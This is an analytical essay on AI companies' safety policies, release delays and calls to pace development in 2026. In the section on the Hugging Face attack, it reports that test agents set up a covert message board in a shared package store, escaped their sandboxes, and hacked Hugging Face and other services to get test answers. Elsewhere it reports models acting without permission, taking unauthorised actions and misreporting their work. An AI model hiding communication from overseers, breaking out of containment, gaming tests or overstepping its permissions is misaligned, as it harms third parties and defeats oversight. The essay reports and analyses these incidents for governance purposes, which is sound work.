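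The promise changed what Anthropic built. To comply with the third level, it developed filters that block questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons, and it found the burden reasonable. It never had to decide what to do about a required safeguard it couldn't build.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to stop, giving three reasons (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act, and the political mood in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build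 the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic likewise argues in its current policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hadn't yet happened when it changed the policy, but it thought this likely enough to prepare for.

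Ambiguous tests would be a problem even without rivals. They would make a joint pause at least as hard to trigger as a lone one, and arguably harder, since every company that wanted to continue could cite the unclear results. The argument about competitors is stronger, but it shows only that pausing alone may be disadvantageous or even harmful in some circumstances. Anthropic could have kept its old promise and added an exception for those circumstances.

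Anthropic's critics mostly objected that the company had broken its word. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought such promises from any AI company were worthless.

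Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was making commitments it couldn't later drop.

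In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who promised what. He also noted that he had previously recommended "escape clauses", which let a company stop keeping its promise if someone who never made it is close to building a more capable model. The critics answered that Anthropic could have put such a clause plainly in the policy, and that a promise the company can change at any time isn't a commitment.

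They seem right about that, and it matters for any agreement between companies. A rival deciding whether to wait needs to know what Anthropic will do once waiting puts it at a disadvantage. The old text suggested that Anthropic would stop, but the company changed it before facing that choice. The new text is weaker, but rivals can probably believe more of it, because it requires less of Anthropic when they race.

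### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The current promises were nearly put to a real test in November 2026. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. A doubled pace means two ordinary years of progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

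On November 10, in papers for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document dated November 9 stated that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company called this assessment uncertain.

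In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of double, from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by that date.

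Anthropic had also rewritten the definition twice that year, in April and July. The July change clarified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, which makes sense. But a company has a lot of room to decide when its duties begin if it defines its own threshold, interprets its own data and can edit the definition as its models approach the threshold.

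The 2025 policy required safeguards for acceleration on this scale, and Anthropic would have had to stop if it didn't have them. Under the current policy, its obligations depend on which case in the table above applies. Other developers are close behind, so Anthropic probably can't show clear evidence of a lead, and it would have to vouch for every close competitor before its promise to match them applied. The remaining case is the one in which it has promised no delay. According to the filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

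### The promises companies made together

Companies have also made joint promises. On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their new models to look for dangers, particularly in biology and hacking, and to share what they learned about getting around safeguards. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies didn't say how the results would affect a decision to release, whether senior managers had to see them, or whether outsiders would test the final version rather than an earlier one. A company could therefore find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise about testing.

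Nine more companies signed over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 by applying a detailed scoring guide, based on the eight commitments, to what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

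A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose this would also score zero, so the study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. But disclosure and conduct are hard to separate in an agreement to delay releases, because companies can only respond to what they can see their rivals doing. A company could also have earned a perfect score without having to delay a release.

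At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

The Seoul commitments are, on paper, the closest the industry has come to a shared promise to stop. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its own model has passed them, and no one can penalize a company that breaks the promise. METR's list of twelve companies with frameworks, compiled after the deadline for publishing them, leaves out eight of the 20 signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI, which did publish frameworks, have since qualified the promise. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following its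 recommendations for the industry if other companies don't, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor is careless. Both positions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which made no exception for competitors. The companies could answer that they are free to consider rivals when setting their thresholds, but then the promise does little to reduce the pressure to race.

### Whether good practice spreads

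Amodei has long argued that a company can improve its rivals' behavior without any agreement. In this "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others adopt it because the techniques are public and because recruits, and sometimes customers, prefer it. Publishing detailed risk analyses also helps the public hold the industry to account. Amodei stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

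Safety frameworks are the best evidence that one company's commitments can influence others. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. Some companies also added comparable filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks by law. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because governments were pushing in the same direction. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the company's first version to May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

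Rivals copied Anthropic's testing, thresholds, publishing and some of its filters, but not its commitment to stop regardless of what others did, which Anthropic eventually dropped as well. Companies seem to follow another's example when a practice does little harm to their business or when their customers and staff reward it. A long pause meets neither condition, so it's the part for which companies most need an agreement.

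The main objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to make safer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety standards, and so draws its rivals into both races. That might be worthwhile if the standards were high enough, but Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's woefully inadequate.

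Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made a similar case by listing Anthropic's actions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the abandoned promise to pause, and Anthropic's remark, after the White House accord of September 2026, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, that the new policy gave the company flexibility it needed, and that the remark could have been handled better. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic a lot commercially, such as strict filters on biology questions and support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular.

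Those costs are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but they don't settle whether its lead does more good than harm. Suppose the industry needs 24 months of safety work at its present rate before a dangerous capability arrives, and that it would have exactly 24 months if Anthropic stayed in second place. If Anthropic's lead shortens that to 18 months, its example has to make the whole industry's safety work a third faster for the work to be finished in time. Both the lost time and the speedup are hard to measure. The speedup should also include only the extra influence Anthropic gains by being first, because Amodei accepts that a company in second place still has some influence.

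Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and its rivals followed, although the leading model at the time was probably OpenAI's GPT-4. This is the clearest success, and it also fits poorly with Amodei's view that the leading company has the most influence.

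## Models and findings held back in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held back or restricted models that were ready, or nearly ready, for customers. The companies made some of these decisions on their own, and others followed an order or request from the US government. No company made its delay conditional on a rival also delaying.

| Model | Who decided | How long | Who had access meanwhile |
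|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic | No plans for a general release | A group of technology companies |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | The government, by order | Six weeks at most for Fable 5 | No customers |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days | 20 partners |
| GPT-6 Astra (August) | OpenAI | About four weeks from the first public warning | OpenAI itself, under stricter rules |
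| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | Never released | No customers |
| Anthropic's next frontier models (November) | Anthropic | Until its misuse filters improve | Not the general public |

### A model for defenders only

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It gave access only to a consortium of technology companies, through a program called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Anthropic limited access because of the model's skill at hacking. It called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported, and wanted the consortium to strengthen that software first. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document describing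 a model's abilities and risks, which it had never done for a model it wasn't selling.

A restricted release like this helps only if defenders fix the flaws before attackers get a similar model. Defenders had roughly four months before OpenAI announced that its own next model might be extremely capable at hacking. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws, about 4% of the total, as fixed and listed 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may miss some repairs, but defenders seem to have found flaws during the delay faster than maintainers could fix them.

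### Orders and requests from the government

The US government began to take a direct part in release decisions with an executive order of June 2, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before a broad release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gave no specifics on safety testing.

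The window therefore delays a release without setting a danger threshold. By its own terms, the order can't be used to create a mandatory license, so a company could hand over a model, wait 30 days and release it whatever the testers found. If every leading company took part, each would lose the same number of days and their relative positions wouldn't change much. But a company that stayed out would gain a month, which is a long time when models are updated this often. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The analysis on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and more scrutiny on national security grounds.

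The government acted much more forcefully against Anthropic the same month, putting two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export control, which restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 generally and Mythos 5 only to selected users. It disputed the order but shut off both models for everyone rather than try to separate customers by nationality. The law firm Steptoe wrote that reporting tied the order to the Commerce Department and a letter from its secretary, Howard Lutnick. No government action had previously led a company to suspend general access to a model. Paying subscribers had Fable 5 back by July 12.

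Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so its customers lost a tool they were using. This differs from a deployment delay in which a company waits to finish its tests. The reason for the government's order also had more to do with who could use the models than with any safeguard Anthropic could have built, although a company facing such an order might restore access sooner by addressing the government's concerns.

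Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The offices wanted time to test the model's security while they were still building the new framework. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI started with 20 partners on June 26 and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

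Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI probably could have refused. But the government had just forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and in March the defense secretary had moved to remove Anthropic from military work. OpenAI had good reason to expect that refusing would hurt its business.

The government may also have played a larger part in other delays than the public knows. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, without announcing it. This makes it harder for a rival to judge from OpenAI's past delays whether it would keep a promise to wait, because officials may have imposed some of them and the rival can't always tell which.

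### What OpenAI did with Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models look more voluntary. In July, after its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which aims to make a model act as people intend. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning for longer. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. The large run restarted on August 28 under new security requirements, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

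On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in its Astra model. It expanded its testing and stopped internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", the level at which its safety framework requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI seems to have kept its written promise in this case.

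Days before OpenAI described its pause on August 18, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's choice is more striking because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the simple two-company game predicts that a company in this position will rush.

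The game's payoffs may not fit a short delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organizations got it first, with paying customers and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. A four-week delay hurts a company less than losing the market, and OpenAI could also expect a disaster soon after the Hugging Face attack to be unusually damaging to it.

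GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company cancelling a release because of a model's behavior. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

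Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, and for customers it amounted to one. They still had GPT-6 Astra, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI gave up one version in a fast series and released the next perhaps a month later than planned. Its rivals carried on, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched a new model on October 23, the month GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

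In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. The objection is strong because OpenAI seems to have acted alone and was equally free to go ahead with the release.

### Anthropic's hold on general releases

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model and would not give new frontier models a general release until its misuse filters improved. This rule applies to all new frontier models, unlike the earlier restriction on Mythos Preview, which was based on that model's capabilities.

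The hold ends when Anthropic meets a condition, not on a fixed date. This is safer, because Anthropic can't end the hold just by waiting. But Anthropic also judges whether the filters are good enough, and it will face more pressure to approve them once it has a finished model to sell. The hold probably had little effect on its business at first. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by November and kept selling its existing models, so customers would notice only when the next one was due. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2 Astra by then.

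### Removing knowledge instead of waiting

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro rather than holding it back, but first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to try to make the model less dangerous. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

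Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor, and so kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. Most of its hacking skill probably came from general ability in programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. The model would have crossed any danger threshold set between 33% and 81%, with or without the removed material.

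Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have kept its useful abilities largely intact. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3 the model led those with downloadable weights on a general index by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. It might have scored higher if it had been trained on everything, but a company worried about falling behind can apparently remove a narrow body of dangerous material from its training data and stay competitive.

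Removing knowledge from a model has another advantage for a company like Moonshot, which let anyone download the model's weights from November 4. Filters and customer checks work only while the developer runs the model itself. Every downloaded copy has the same gap in its knowledge, although a determined user could train the missing material back in. Hacking depends heavily on general skill, so for that risk removal looks like a useful addition to a delay but a poor replacement for one. It might work better for dangers that depend more on specialized facts.

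### The joint statement on cryptography

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI acted together to hold back research findings. Anthropic had published earlier, less serious results in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. None of these attacks affected systems in use. Later, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies reported them to the government.

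US agencies made the disclosures public on December 2. They said the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but were not an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and is not affected by the newly found weaknesses. Neither the agencies nor the companies identified the vulnerable standards, and this lack of detail fed increasingly dire speculation, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. On December 5 the companies and the government issued coordinated statements to calm the speculation, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*.

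In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, the two companies listed what they had restricted:

- They limited access to the findings.
- They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They tightened security around their most capable models.
- They were adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

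The companies did not announce a pause in the research, although VandeHei reported that the administration had asked for one and that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA pushed back on such reports on December 8. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The restrictions were therefore only partly voluntary, because the companies chose them while consulting the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

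The companies defended their testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They added that American labs are not the only ones doing this work, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses, but a weaker one for continuing to develop an attack after finding a weakness. Defenders already know that the remedy is to switch to the new standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Each further result would make a theft of the work more damaging. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

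More research could still show how urgent the switch is, or reveal a weakness in the new standards before everyone depends on them. A narrower pause would have allowed this research by stopping work on making the known attacks practical while letting tests of the replacements continue.

Alaga and Schuett had considered a halt to both dangerous research and its publication. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed to hold back only publication, which is much easier to check than a halt to research. Google, which had reported some progress of its own to the government, did not join the statement.

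## The 2026 calls to slow down together and the White House accord

In the second half of 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down, and six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Nothing they jointly endorsed or signed required any of them to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer, but each acted alone, after its own agents had misbehaved in tests.

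### The Hugging Face attack

The trouble began during training experiments on models that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. On May 12, an agent left a note for others in a shared store of software packages. Over the following weeks, agents used the store as a message board and exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board. Engineers rebuilt the store, incidentally erasing the board, and testing resumed.

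By July 8 the agents had built a new board. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Nearly all the tasks they discussed on the board were from those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

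OpenAI's security staff got an alert on July 19, and the company disclosed its part in the attack two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

A promise to delay releases would not have prevented the attack, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. Better monitoring might have prevented it. OpenAI had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

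### Two separate pauses

OpenAI responded by stopping several kinds of work for different lengths of time, and described these pauses on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | From just after the incident until each kind of work met new controls |
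| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least until August 26 |
| Astra work that didn't meet the strictest security rules | Until OpenAI moved it to safer systems |

Smaller training runs and tests continued. Seetharaman reported that OpenAI did not reply when Reuters asked when the two weeks began. They fell between the alert on July 19 and the announcement on August 18.

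The company said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models being monitored. It also adopted a trigger for future pauses. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Unlike most danger thresholds, this one depends on what a model does, so it can work even when nobody has predicted the model's capabilities.

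At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused, halting training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause followed two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The disclosure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in August, reported by Axios, that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

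The two pauses may have overlapped, but neither company announced its pause in advance, so neither could count on the other to slow down. A company that learns of a rival's pause afterwards can only take it into account in its next decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

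### What the staff statement asked for

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

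A copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* from that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon passed 1,200. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed.

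Those are small shares, but the signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. OpenAI was cautious about timing, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

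The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thought a planned response would be better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, preferred to have the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, although the statement was a request to the government.

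The statement is therefore good evidence that many senior people want a way to slow down, but weak evidence that they would agree on when to use it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the recent hacks or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures.

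The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws were more direct. In a September 4 letter to the companies, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the companies themselves to work together and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Two days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

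### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compared trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, he wrote, offer plenty of evidence about how AI can go wrong. Amodei thinks companies could greatly reduce the danger by spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

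Amodei was persuaded that the time had come by the Hugging Face attack and by how much faster AI had been advancing since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

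The argument about 2023 is reasonable for alignment experiments, but companies could have used extra time for work that didn't depend on better models, such as agreeing on danger thresholds, setting up a shared auditor and working out how to verify a pause. Alaga and Schuett had described most of this work by September 2023. Almost three years later, Amodei signed a statement saying the world still lacked the tools to slow down.

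Amodei's reasoning also doesn't show when a company should stop waiting for better models to study, since next year's models will nearly always be more informative than this year's. The company has to judge whether the danger is growing faster than its knowledge, and Amodei's forecast for the next 6 to 12 months suggests he thinks it is.

### The three steps

The essay proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

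1. *Embedded evaluators*: each frontier developer takes them in on an ongoing basis. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains models, as well as the finished models.
2. *Coordination in democracies*: companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
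3. *Global coordination*: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of them. It only proposed the other two steps, since it can't carry them out alone. Amodei also put a limit on the second step, because he doesn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China.

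For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to Huamani and Chan. The most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models for dangers before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Recursive self-improvement is also the first of his two reasons for slowing down, so the easier agreements would mostly not address that concern.

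### Who endorsed the essay, and who promised something

Three rivals responded within nine hours. Berkowitz quotes their posts:

| | Words of support | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None in the post |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators, in a separate post |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward" | None in the post |

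Hassabis added, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct." Those details include how much to slow down, for how long, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that cheated. A company could sincerely agree with the statements in the middle column without changing its release schedule.

Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which it could do better as a private company. Staying private doesn't slow research, but it may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders to release models quickly.

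OpenAI also said it had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said this at a briefing in Washington, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Lehane compared the work to that of airlines and aircraft makers, which have cooperated on safety for decades while competing for customers.

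The comparison works for sharing safety lessons, such as a method for catching rogue agents, which may help every company and needn't delay anyone's next model. It works less well for delaying releases, because a company that holds back a model may lose business. Lehane's account, as reported by Kitson, doesn't mention any agreement about speed. Altman and Lehane both said that safety work needn't wait for an exemption from competition law, whereas Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. Both views could be right, because sharing safety methods raises fewer legal problems than agreeing to hold back products.

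### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

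1. Internal controls monitor each frontier model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
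4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

These layers might have helped in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for the tests, and what one team saw in May didn't reach the leaders who needed to know in July. A team that checked the controls could have found that the monitors were off, and a clear route to the board could have helped the warning get there. The accord also improves on the 2023 White House commitments, under which companies never said whether senior managers had to see the test results.

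But the accord requires no delay, sets no deadline or penalty, and gives nobody the power to stop a release. A company could set up all four layers and still release every model on schedule. The duty to fix problems might delay a release in practice, but the committee that enforces it belongs to the company selling the model. The auditors report to that committee, not to rivals, so the accord does little to help a company tell whether the others are waiting.

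Nothing forces a company to comply with the accord, either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, laws might eventually make sense. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings are the part of the accord most likely to lead to a joint slowdown, but Nvidia would take part in them, and it sells more chips when AI companies train more.

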